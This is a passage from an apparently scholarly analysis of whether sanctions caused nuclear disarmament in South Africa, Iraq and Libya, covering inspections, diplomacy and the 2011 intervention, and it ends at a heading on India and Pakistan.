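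The delay also gave officials time to hide the weapons programme. They knew that inspectors would find traces of weapons-grade uranium at the Y-plant, so they planned to admit making the uranium but deny making bombs. Stumpf said they feared that an admission in 1991 would make people treat South Africa as another Iraq. The safeguards agreement took effect in September, and inspectors made 22 visits over the next two years. At first they compared the uranium that had entered each plant with what had come out and did not ask what it had been for, so officials did not have to lie, according to Stumpf.

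On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and destroyed them. Inspectors visited the weapons factory the next day. They then checked the records of uranium transfers between Armscor and the Atomic Energy Corporation. In July they watched workers make the test shafts unusable. The IAEA confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994.

One discrepancy took much longer to resolve. Some of the uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, seemed to be missing, probably because plant staff had estimated the contents of waste drums from averages. The IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity until 2010, after opening and measuring every drum. South Africa cooperated throughout, which suggests that verifying an uncooperative government's past would be even harder.

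### Why the government disarmed

For *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), Liberman interviewed dozens of South African policymakers about the decisions to arm and disarm. He found some support for explanations based on security, the interests of the agencies involved and economic pressure, but could not decide between them because their predictions overlapped. Purkitt and Burgess criticised him in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions* (2002) for leaving out political psychology. Later archival work fills in the dates, which help in assessing some explanations more than others.

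**The threat receded.** In the first half of 1988, Cuba was reinforcing its troops near Namibia, which South Africa controlled. A ceasefire followed in August, but South Africa reopened a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari that autumn in case the ceasefire failed. Under the agreement of 22 December 1988, Cuba would withdraw from Angola and Namibia would become independent. De Klerk ordered disarmament eleven months later. He told Möser in a 2017 interview that because the situation had changed, possible opponents no longer had arguments for keeping the bomb.

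The Soviet Union did not dissolve until December 1991, after South Africa had dismantled its last bomb, so its collapse cannot explain the decision. But by 1989 it was already withdrawing from the region's conflicts. A better objection to explaining the decision by the end of the Soviet threat appears in Babbage's *White Elephants* (2004), which draws on Liberman to argue that keeping a few secret bombs would not have endangered South Africa and that scrapping them saved little money. The end of the threat explains why the government could do without the weapons, but not why it destroyed them.

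**The government wanted to end its isolation.** In a September 1988 memorandum against relying on the bomb, foreign ministry officials argued that it had not deterred ANC attacks or foreign boycotts, and that refusing to confirm or deny its existence had increased the pressure on South Africa. De Klerk later recalled that Pik Botha had urged him to release Mandela, dismantle the weapons and join the NPT. In September 1989 de Klerk presented these steps to a small group of ministers and officials as the way to regain international respect.

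This explains why de Klerk went as far as joining the treaty and admitting inspectors. It would have been a poor reason to disarm without political reform, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union told South African diplomats in December 1989 that they could offer little while apartheid remained. Once de Klerk had decided to abandon apartheid, a settlement with the rest of the world was within reach, but a secret arsenal could spoil it.

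**White leaders did not want the ANC to inherit the bomb.** Babbage finds this explanation the most convincing and argues that de Klerk joined the NPT to constrain a future ANC government. Pabian thought the government must have worried about who would inherit the weapons, though it never officially admitted this. Participants disagree about the motive. Niel Barnard, then head of national intelligence, said he had feared the weapons would reach the ANC, partly because Mandela was close to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Stumpf said this was not de Klerk's motive, although handing over nuclear weapons would have made a difficult transfer of power even harder.

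MacKinnon reports that Möser found no support for the inheritance motive in the archives or his interviews. But an earlier article by van Wyk and Möser cites a November 1989 foreign ministry memorandum, according to which the atomic energy corporation wanted South Africa to join the treaty quickly because the ANC might take over. So some officials had this concern, though nobody has shown that it influenced de Klerk. The concern did not extend to the highly enriched uranium, which the government kept in the country under safeguards and the ANC inherited.

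The timing is evidence against the view that sanctions forced South Africa to give up its bombs. On 3 September 1985, as banks were calling in loans, P. W. Botha and senior ministers reviewed the programme. They kept the target of seven weapons and approved 36 million rand for new and improved facilities, though they dropped plans to make plutonium. South Africa was still finishing another bomb in 1989, three years after the sanctions of 1986.

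At a cabinet meeting in December 1989, ministers heard that sanctions were hurting, oil was short and debt repayments were slowing the economy. De Klerk replied that the government could hold out for another ten or fifteen years but would do better to negotiate before it had to. He was talking about negotiations over white rule, and he had already ordered an end to the nuclear programme. The remark shows that sanctions influenced a leader who thought he still had a choice, but it is evidence about apartheid rather than about the decision to give up the bombs.

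The first three explanations fit together fairly well. Peace in Angola and Namibia made the bomb unnecessary, de Klerk's plan to end apartheid made it a liability, and the prospect of an ANC government gave some officials a reason to hurry. The effect of the change of leader is harder to isolate, because P. W. Botha had a stroke in January 1989, within weeks of the Angola agreement, and nobody can know whether he would eventually have dismantled the bombs too.

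### What sanctions can claim

The nuclear sanctions contributed very little to the outcome. Threats stopped a test in 1977, and the foreign ministry's memorandum shows that isolation later gave critics of the bomb an argument, but the fuel cut-offs neither prevented the arsenal nor ended it. The sanctions against apartheid contributed more, because they gave de Klerk a reason to seek a political settlement, and the settlement made disarmament worthwhile. Their effect on the bomb was indirect, and it cannot be separated from the effect of South African resistance to apartheid, which had also helped to bring about the sanctions.

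Hufbauer and colleagues multiply a score for the result by a score for the sanctions' contribution, so the verdict on South Africa depends on this judgment. Dismantlement would earn the full 4 for the result. The case is then a success if the sanctions' contribution rates 3, for a product of 12, but a failure if it rates 2, for a product of 8. A 3 is defensible for the apartheid sanctions but far too generous for the nuclear ones.

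Either way, South Africa is weak evidence that sanctions can make a threatened government disarm. While the government feared attack, it kept building bombs through the most expensive sanctions it ever faced. Few governments under pressure to disarm are in the position South Africa was in when it gave them up. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the president was preparing to share power and could meet the demands about apartheid as well as those about the bomb.

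## Iraq, which disarmed and was not believed

Iraq ended its nuclear programme in 1991, but it lied about the programme at first and destroyed many of its other weapons in secret. South Africa, by contrast, kept records that eventually let inspectors check what had happened to its bombs. In March 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had, and the sanctions lasted until that May.

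### The terms of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council banned almost all trade and financial dealings with Iraq. The sanctions were meant to make Iraq leave Kuwait, but they failed. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, but stopped well short of Baghdad and left Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, in power. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) cites Charles Duelfer, later a senior UN inspector, who recalled that Council members tacitly expected Saddam's government to collapse soon.

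On 3 April 1991, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which made disarming Iraq the new purpose of the sanctions. Iraq accepted the resolution three days later. It had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and everything connected with making nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA took charge of nuclear disarmament, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took charge of the rest. Inspectors were to supervise the destruction.

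The resolution set different conditions for lifting the bans on Iraq's exports and imports. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, chiefly oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund for Iraq's victims and agreed that disarmament was complete. Under paragraph 21, every 60 days the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq, taking into account the government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all other relevant resolutions. Complete disarmament would therefore entitle Iraq to sell oil but not to import freely.

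Even the first promise depended on the Council, because the sanctions would continue until it agreed to end them. A permanent member's veto usually protects a country from sanctions, but here any permanent member could use its veto to prolong them. MERIP (1995), a research group on the Middle East, called this a "reverse veto" and noted that the resolutions allowed conflicting interpretations of what Iraq had to do.

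### Destruction without records

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, listed 53 Scud-type missiles and some chemical weapons. Iraq denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. Inspections in June and September showed that the nuclear denial was false.

Meanwhile Iraq was secretly destroying weapons it had not declared. *Regime Strategic Intent* (Iraq Survey Group, 2004) describes what an American-led team learned after the 2003 invasion from captured documents, site visits and interviews with imprisoned officials. The team judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It also found no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud missiles after 1991.

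Iraq destroyed its biological weapons in secret, rather than hand them to inspectors, because it wanted to deny that they had ever existed. After Resolution 687, its leaders decided not to declare the programme and ordered staff to remove all evidence of it. A CIA review quoted by Koch and colleagues called the wider pattern "cheat and retreat". Iraq hid things and, when inspectors came close, tried to put matters right, usually in secret and without documentation. Saddam also thought at first that the sanctions would not last, so a full confession probably seemed unnecessary.

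The nuclear programme was harder to hide. Inspectors forced Saddam to admit that it existed and to surrender or destroy its parts. His officials still hid documents, and from about 1992 they moved many of the scientists to related military work to preserve their skills. By the end of 1998 the IAEA had removed all weapons-usable nuclear material from Iraq and had traced the programme from uranium supplies to early work on a weapon. It found no sign that Iraq had ever made a meaningful amount of fissile material or still had the equipment to do so, though it could not completely rule out hidden equipment.

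UNSCOM destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and oversaw the destruction of almost 700 tonnes of chemical agent. It also accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 imported Scuds. It could not establish how many biological weapons Iraq had made or whether any were left.

### Proving that nothing was left

In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials expected him to talk, so they quickly gave inspectors new information and blamed him for the earlier lies. They admitted that Iraq had produced biological weapons and had planned a crash programme to build a bomb with uranium from research reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. That summer Iraq had been pressing UNSCOM to certify that its work was finished. After the admissions, inspectors instead wondered what else Iraq was hiding and searched harder.

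A simple calculation shows why earlier lies cost Iraq so much. Let *h* be the chance, before a search, that a country is hiding weapons, and *d* the chance that the search would find them if they existed. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the country is hiding weapons becomes

*h* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *h* × *d*)

With *h* at 50 per cent and *d* at 60 per cent, an empty search lowers the chance to 29 per cent. An inspector who has caught the country in repeated lies might start with *h* at 90 per cent, and the same empty search then lowers the chance only to 78 per cent. Obstruction reduces *d*, which makes an empty search less informative. If *d* is only 20 per cent, an empty search lowers the chance from 50 per cent to 44 per cent.

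Records could have helped, but Iraq had destroyed many of them along with the weapons. It declared that it had filled 157 aerial bombs with biological agent. The Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them, but the group could not account for up to 25 and was unsure that 157 was the right total. By then the Americans and British occupied the country and, according to the Acronym Institute, had more than 1,200 experts with unlimited access. Without the destroyed records, Saddam's government probably could not have settled the question either.

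Inspectors came much closer to resolving questions about Iraq's nuclear program than about its other weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council in February 2003 that no nuclear disarmament issues were unresolved by December 1998, and that renewed inspections had found no evidence of banned nuclear work. Other inspectors still had questions about nerve agent, anthrax and missiles. Iraq got no sanctions relief for its nuclear disarmament alone, because paragraph 22 of Resolution 687 required disarmament in every category.

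Saddam also had a reason not to look completely disarmed. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the war of 1980–88, and that his unconventional weapons had kept the coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. Duelfer, who led the Survey Group in its final months, testified that Saddam had kept his capabilities ambiguous mainly to deter Iran. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, reported Duelfer's finding that many senior Iraqi officers did not know until late 2002 whether the weapons existed. If Saddam had convinced the inspectors that he had disarmed, he would also have shown Iran that Iraq was weaker than it seemed.

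It is hard to say how much of the ambiguity was deliberate. The CIA review attributed much of the suspicious behaviour to extreme distrust of outsiders and a devotion to secrecy that undermined Iraq's attempts to show cooperation. Saddam may have wanted to persuade the Council that Iraq had disarmed but been unwilling to let foreigners see how his security services worked.

### What Washington required

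President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want to lift the sanctions while Saddam was in power. The Clinton administration took a similar position, even after it had concluded that the nuclear programme was gone. On 11 February 1997 Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, told a House committee in her *Opening Statement* (1997) that Iraq's nuclear capability "has been dismantled". In her *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997), given at Georgetown University on 26 March, she rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons of mass destruction. She said Iraq had to obey every relevant resolution and prove its peaceful intentions, and she thought the evidence "overwhelming" that Saddam's intentions would never be peaceful. She added that a change of government could lead to a change in American policy.

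Iraq's ambassador to the UN, Nizar Hamdoon, protested the next day in his *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, quoting paragraph 22 against Albright. He was right about oil exports, because that paragraph did not mention human rights, Kuwaiti prisoners or peaceful intentions. Albright's wider conditions had a better basis in paragraph 21, which covered sales to Iraq. The legal argument made little practical difference, since the United States could withhold its agreement under either paragraph.

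Albright had reasons to doubt that Iraq had disarmed. She cited the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekeus, who thought it highly likely that Iraq still had a working Scud force. But her speech gave Saddam little reason to remove those doubts, because she said that settling the weapons question would not be enough to end sanctions.

In February 1998, after a crisis over access, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a return to inspections and promised that the UN would consider lifting sanctions once inspections were complete. RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1998) reported that on 25 February the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, called lifting sanctions "a long way off". Iraq stopped the inspections again in October and let them resume in November. On 15 December the IAEA reported adequate cooperation, while UNSCOM reported new restrictions. The United States and Britain began bombing the next day, and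 inspectors did not return until November 2002.

American policy better explains what happened later than Iraq's first lies, which it cannot explain because Iraq made its false declaration a month before Bush's remark. According to the Survey Group, Saddam thought by 1998 that he had met the Council's demands, and he stopped expecting an early end to the sanctions when they remained in place.

### The cost to Iraqis

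Iraq's economy had shrunk sharply before the sanctions began. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* reports that real output per person fell by 57 per cent between 1980 and 1988, during the war with Iran, and fell further before the UN let Iraq resume large oil sales in the 1990s. Iraq's health ministry later estimated that health care funding fell by 90 per cent during the 1990s. Bombing, war debts and bad management also damaged the economy, so neither these figures nor the loss of national product that Pape cites measures the effect of sanctions alone.

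Resolution 687 allowed food imports, but Iraq could not pay for enough without selling oil. In August 1991 the Council offered to allow limited sales, with up to 30 per cent of the revenue going to compensation. Saddam refused such arrangements for five years. In 1996 he accepted the Oil-for-Food programme, under which Iraq sold oil and the UN controlled how it spent the money.

The best-known claim about child deaths under the sanctions was wrong. A 1999 survey by Unicef, the UN children's agency, appeared to show that child deaths in central and southern Iraq had more than doubled in ten years. Unicef said 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. But Saddam's government had supplied the interviewers in those regions. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares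 the results with three large surveys done after his fall. An analysis of the 1999 data had put the death rate of children under five at 131 per 1,000 births in 1994–99. The later surveys put it at about 40 in 1995–2000 and show only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. The paper concludes that the government rigged the 1999 survey to get the sanctions lifted.

The true number of extra deaths remains uncertain. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites an estimate of no more than 68,000 for 1991–96, from a group that examined an error-filled Iraqi census. *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, a study of many countries, finds that sanctions damage health on a scale similar to armed conflict, so the fraud does not show that they are harmless.

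The sanctions hurt ordinary Iraqis most, and the government found ways around them. The Iraq Survey Group calculated that the government took in more than $11 billion outside UN control, including over $7.5 billion through trade agreements with other governments. By the end of 1999, Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

### Successful disarmament and a broken promise

The Survey Group found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991. Duelfer said that Saddam was further from a bomb in 2003 than in 1991 (Mail & Guardian), and that the time Iraq needed to build one had tended to grow while sanctions lasted (Washington Times, 2004). An American official who helped compile the Survey Group's report told journalists that sanctions had persuaded Saddam to disarm (Salon, 2004).

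Iraq accepted the disarmament terms in 1991 because it had lost a war, and inspectors then uncovered much of what it tried to keep. By Pape's criteria, force rather than sanctions explains that outcome. The sanctions mattered more afterwards, when they limited Iraq's money and imports and gave Saddam a strong reason not to restart the weapons programs, since his main aim was to end the sanctions.

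This is puzzling if the Americans had already convinced him that compliance would bring no relief, because a very low *p* in the target's calculation should lead a government to absorb the sanctions and continue its programme. But Saddam was also courting Russia, France and China, and he expected the sanctions to collapse as other countries lost interest in enforcing them. The Survey Group judged that starting any banned programme would have risked that progress. Divisions in the Council therefore weakened the sanctions but also gave Saddam a reason to stay disarmed.

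Saddam Hussein might not have stayed disarmed. Senior Iraqis told the Iraq Survey Group they assumed he would restart the nuclear programme once the sanctions ended. The evidence is weak, because investigators found no written plan and relied heavily on prisoners who feared prosecution. Even so, lifting the sanctions would have been risky. Resolution 687 had provided for long-term monitoring to reduce that risk, and the monitoring could have continued after Iraq regained the right to sell oil.

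Miller, writing for CNAS in 2019, treats Iraq as the first of several cases in which the United States punished a government that had limited its nuclear programme. Iraq dismantled its weapons, the sanctions stayed, and the United States then overthrew Saddam in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. Miller argues that this behaviour makes the next target less likely to believe American promises of sanctions relief.

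Saddam is a poor example of good-faith disarmament, because he gave up the weapons but not in the way the Council demanded. A more open government might have won over more of the Council's members, but statements by Bush and Albright make it doubtful that openness would have won over the United States, whose agreement Iraq needed. Other governments could therefore reasonably conclude that disarming would not protect them from a sanctioning state that wanted them gone. North Korea has cited Iraq as a reason to keep its weapons, although Gaddafi gave up Libya's programme nine months after the invasion.

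## Libya, which gave up its programme in 2003

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and began seeking a nuclear weapon the following year. On 19 December 2003 he abandoned the attempt in a deal with the United States and Britain. President George W. Bush credited the invasion of Iraq, but officials who had negotiated with Libya gave more credit to years of talks and economic pressure. In 2011 the United States and Britain helped to overthrow Gaddafi, and governments have since argued about whether he should have trusted the two countries.

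### A programme that barely worked

Gaddafi tried to buy a finished bomb, but China, Pakistan and India refused. Libya ratified the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union made that a condition of supplying a research reactor. It then spent heavily on nuclear equipment that it had too few trained people to use. In the 1980s, for example, it bought a modular uranium conversion plant, but only partly assembled it and never ran it.

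Libya's best equipment came from A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme who sold nuclear technology through a smuggling network. Khan's main product was the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235. An enrichment plant needs thousands of these machines, linked in groups called cascades.

The IAEA's final overview of the programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), lists what Libya obtained. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of an old design and parts for 200 more. It first ran a single machine successfully in October 2000. It started to install three small cascades but had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. Libya also received two centrifuges of a better design in September 2000, and then ordered 10,000 of them. Large shipments of parts began arriving in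 December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, so Libya could not complete the machines.

Khan's network also supplied documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. The inspectors found no sign that Libya had started work on one, and concluded that it could not design or make the components.

Libya had imported about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and had no working plant to make more. The gas contained about 1.35 tonnes of uranium, including less than 10 kilograms of uranium-235. Each of South Africa's bombs had used 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

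*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a programme that failed repeatedly for three decades. Such a programme should have been easy to give up, unless the government thought it had more than it did. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's head, Matuq Matuq, both estimated that Libya had been five years from a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, calls this unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Other officials told her that it had not been much of a programme and that Libya had been well rewarded for giving it up.

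Gaddafi probably believed the optimistic version, since Libya paid Khan $100 million to $200 million for the large centrifuge plant. But a bomb five years away could not protect him in 2003, so he had less to lose by giving up the programme than a ruler with a finished arsenal would have.

### What the sender has to get right

Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, explain why American pressure failed for two decades and then succeeded. Like Hufbauer and colleagues, they start from what the target state stands to lose and gain. They then set three criteria for the strategy of the state applying the pressure.

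Proportionality means that the sender's aims match its means, so a sender that stops short of full-scale war must limit its aims. Jentleson and Whytock draw the crucial line between changing a government's policy and removing the government. Reciprocity means that both sides understand which concession earns which reward. The target should not expect the reward without making the concession, or fear that the sender will withhold it. Coercive credibility means that the target believes refusal will have consequences.

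The rest of Jentleson and Whytock's explanation concerns the target's domestic politics. Even a dictator needs support from officials, soldiers and businessmen. Those who would lose from compliance act as "circuit breakers" and resist outside pressure, while those who would gain act as "transmission belts" and press the ruler to give way. The same sanctions can therefore fail in one decade and work in the next if the balance between these groups changes.

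### Three periods of pressure

The economic figures below come from Jentleson and Whytock.

| Period | Outside pressure | Libya's economy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–88 | US oil embargo from 1982; full US sanctions and air strikes in 1986 | Italy's share of Libyan oil sales rises from 19 per cent (1980) to 33 per cent (1987); production stays at Libya's OPEC quota | Failure: terrorism and the weapons programmes continue |
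| 1989–98 | UN bans on flights and arms from 1992, and on some oil equipment from 1993 | Output falls 30 per cent in 1993; growth averages under 1 per cent a year from 1992; inflation reaches 50 per cent and unemployment 30 per cent | Mixed: less terrorism, but a renewed nuclear effort |
| 1999–2003 | UN sanctions end in stages; US sanctions remain | Oil rises from $12 to $28 a barrel; annual oil revenue rises from under $6 billion (1998) to almost $12 billion | Success: Libya settles the Lockerbie case and gives up its weapons programmes |

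President Reagan's administration said it wanted Libya to change its policies, but was also trying to get rid of Gaddafi. The CIA assessed in 1984 that only his fall would bring lasting change. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub, American aircraft struck military sites, terrorist camps and Gaddafi's family compound.

Reagan's threats were credible, but his policy failed on the other two criteria. European countries bought the oil that Americans no longer could, and Gaddafi had nothing to gain by complying with a government that wanted him gone. The US raid temporarily increased his support at home and weakened his rivals in the government. His revolutionary committees, which policed political opponents and backed violent movements abroad, blocked outside pressure for change. After the raid, Gaddafi said that the Arabs needed an atomic bomb to defend themselves.

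In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Three years later the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the bombing and demanded that Libya hand them over, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and end its support for terrorism. The Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them the next year. Libya's economy slumped, partly because of the sanctions and partly because of low oil prices and bad economic management. In 1993 Gaddafi put down an attempted coup, and from 1995 to 1998 fighting between his government and Islamist groups killed about 600 people.

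Jentleson and Whytock think that American policy became proportionate in the early 1990s, because Gaddafi could have met all five demands and stayed in power. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on how Libya came to disarm, argues that the United States did not really drop the goal of regime change until 1998. The later date fits Libyan behaviour better. In 1992 Gaddafi secretly approached Washington through two former American officials, but it showed little interest. The relatives of the Lockerbie victims opposed any compromise before Libya had met the demands about the bombing. Libyan officials concluded that they would get nothing for giving up the nuclear programme, and in 1995 they decided to expand it.

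By the late 1990s African and Arab governments wanted to lift the UN sanctions, and Russia and Nelson Mandela called for a compromise over the trial. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to try the suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan assured Gaddafi in writing that the trial would not be used to undermine his government. The suspects arrived on 5 April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

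The offer also separated two disputes. Libya could end the UN sanctions by settling the Lockerbie case and the American sanctions by giving up its weapons. *They Will Laugh at Us* argues that this made agreement possible, because Libya could concede on one issue and be rewarded for it before deciding on the other. Iraq had no such option under Resolution 687, which offered no sanctions relief for nuclear disarmament alone.

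Libya gave up its programme after most other countries had lifted their sanctions and its oil revenue had doubled. The remaining American sanctions still kept out investment that it could not get elsewhere. American companies had built much of its oil industry, and the head of Libya's national oil company said in 1999 that his staff had searched junkyards for parts. By 2003 the country was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. A government under sanctions counts such lost opportunities as harm, even when its income is rising.

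These losses strengthened officials who wanted foreign investment, and those officials passed the pressure of sanctions on to Gaddafi. They had argued with hard-liners in the mid-1990s while he avoided taking sides, but in 1998 he backed the pro-investment officials. Sanctions therefore deserve part of the credit, although in 1998 they would have been judged a failure on nuclear weapons.

### Taking regime change off the table

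A ruler gains nothing by complying if the country imposing sanctions means to overthrow him anyway. Washington could keep its threat to use force against Libya, but it had to convince Gaddafi that it would carry out the threat only if he refused the deal.

Libyan negotiators asked for this assurance at almost every stage of both the Lockerbie and the weapons talks. In 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Gaddafi that a weapons deal would bring normal relations. In November 2003 the CIA's negotiator, Stephen Kappes, delivered a personal message from Bush that he wanted friendship.

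Some American officials wanted more than a change of policy from Libya. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, reportedly argued for adding democracy and human rights to the agenda. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, favoured regime change, and the British persuaded the White House to keep him out of the talks. The Americans and British also kept the talks secret from Israel, which might have demanded harsher terms or attacked Libya.

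Washington clearly sent these signals, but it is less clear that they changed Gaddafi's mind. Much of the evidence comes from Western negotiators and Saif al-Islam, who all had reasons to present the deal as a product of trust. The Libyans' repeated requests for assurance are better evidence because they date from when the outcome was still uncertain.

### Whether the Iraq war decided it

Libya's talks with the United States began long before the Iraq war, although Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, liked to point out that Gaddafi announced his decision five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. According to Martin Indyk, who led the American side, Libya offered to end its weapons programmes in May 1999, nearly four years before the invasion of Iraq. The Americans wanted to deal with Lockerbie first. They suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of a leak during the presidential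 election, and the Bush administration resumed them in October 2001.

The 1999 offer does not prove that Libya would have disarmed without the Iraq war. Libya ordered the 10,000 centrifuges after making that offer and paid for them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it had more reason to fear the United States. Gaddafi seems to have been exploring a deal while building a bomb in case there was no deal.

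In early 2003 Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence about the weapons. Negotiations began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, so the invasion cannot have caused the approach, although the prospect of it might have. Jentleson and Whytock quote an American official who said that force in Iraq and Afghanistan had a "demonstration effect". They accept that this effect mattered, but think it was probably not the most important factor.

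The invasion of Iraq may have frightened Gaddafi, but it did not make him confess. Meetings in April, May and August made little progress, and in September he angrily told Kappes that Libya had no banned weapons. He had told his foreign minister that the Americans had implicated Saddam and now wanted to implicate Libya too. From his point of view, an admission might give them a reason to attack.

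The discovery of a cargo had a more visible effect. In early October 2003 American and British intelligence services intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and had it searched in the Italian port of Taranto. Five containers labelled as used machine parts held centrifuge parts. Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the White House kept it secret. Kappes and a British intelligence officer told the Libyans privately on 7 October.

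Libya could no longer plausibly deny the programme. Saif al-Islam said later that the discreet handling had reassured his father that the American and British governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Within two weeks Libya let in a team of experts from both countries, though it still concealed much of its nuclear work. On 20 November the CIA gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with Matuq. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libya admitted that it had wanted nuclear weapons and handed over the bomb design.

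Western intelligence was less complete than it must have seemed to the Libyan government. The searchers at Taranto missed another container of centrifuge parts on the same ship, according to *IAEA*, an Arms Control Association article on the later inspections.

American soldiers captured Saddam on 13 December, after Libya had already revealed the most secret parts of its programme. The news made Gaddafi hesitate, and Libya suggested postponing the announcement and asked for fresh promises that the United States would not seek regime change. Blair telephoned Gaddafi a few days later and assured him that both governments would respond well to a clear statement. The capture nearly delayed the deal, so Cheney's example suggests the opposite of what he claimed.

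The invasion of Iraq probably made Gaddafi more anxious to settle, but he disclosed nothing important until he had been caught and then reassured. Nobody can know whether he would have settled as quickly, or at all, without the war.

### What Libya gave up and what it got

Libya shipped its centrifuge parts and enrichment equipment to the United States in January 2004, within weeks of the announcement. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) describes how inspectors checked the uranium ore concentrate that stayed in Libya. They counted all 6,367 drums, tested 160 chosen at random and took samples from another 23. Libya also let the IAEA visit places and interview people beyond what its agreements required.

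Like Iraq, Libya lacked some of the documents it needed to prove its account. In 2008 the IAEA still could not reconstruct the whole programme, but it considered the outstanding issues closed. It called Libya's statements "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it cannot fully confirm an account but has no credible evidence against it. Inspectors with open access were more likely to find anything hidden, so finding nothing was more reassuring than in Iraq. Bush and Blair also wanted the deal to succeed so that other governments would follow Libya's example.

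The rewards came in steps. The United States ended its ban on travel to Libya in February 2004, began easing sanctions in April and lifted most of the rest in September. It restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism the next month. In 2007 Libya won a seat on the Security Council. Settling the Lockerbie case had cost it $2.7 billion in compensation, or about $10 million for each victim.

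A year after the announcement, *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) called the country a model for ending a nuclear programme by changing a regime's behaviour rather than the regime. Many of the Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in the next two years felt cheated. The end of sanctions had not revived the wider economy as they had hoped, and they resented being treated as second-class members of international bodies. They also felt humiliated that people thought they had disarmed for fear of sharing Saddam's fate.

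Some of these interviews took place before the United States had restored full relations, so the officials may have been judging the deal too early. But one complaint was that Libya never received the security guarantee its negotiators had asked for. The Americans and British had instead indicated that they would sell it military equipment.

### The intervention of 2011

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011, and he used the army against it. The Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft, including American and British ones, attacked his forces for months, and in October rebels captured and killed him.

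According to the memoirs and interviews cited in *They Will Laugh at Us*, President Obama and his advisers hardly discussed the 2003 deal when they debated whether to intervene. They talked mainly about preventing a massacre and supporting democracy in the region. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that bombing Libya might convince countries such as Iran that they needed nuclear weapons.

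Whether the intervention broke a promise depends partly on which promise is meant. In a letter signed in June 2006, Britain and Libya each agreed not to threaten or use force against the other's territory or political independence. The United States never gave a formal guarantee, but its negotiators repeatedly said they did not want regime change. *They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that both governments broke their word. William Burns, who negotiated for the United States, wrote that Gaddafi kept his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

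The British and Americans have a reasonable defence. They had promised not to punish Libya for the weapons it admitted to, and in 2011 they were responding to how Gaddafi treated his own people. The 2006 letter repeated the UN Charter's ban on force, but the Charter lets the Security Council authorise exceptions. This defence is weaker for the later part of the campaign, because the Council had authorised force to protect civilians and the intervention ended with the government's fall.

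Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer, years before the uprising, that one of his father's hardest questions had been whether disarming would make it easier for Western powers to support a popular revolt. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* records that Iran's supreme leader and North Korea's state news agency have both cited Gaddafi's fall as a warning against disarmament.

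Keeping the programme would probably not have saved Gaddafi. A working bomb might well have kept NATO away, but by 2003 Libya had received only two centrifuges of the better design, and it could not design or make the components of a weapon. If Gaddafi had refused the deal, he would probably have faced the uprising under American sanctions and still without a bomb.

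## India and Pakistan under sanctions they outlasted

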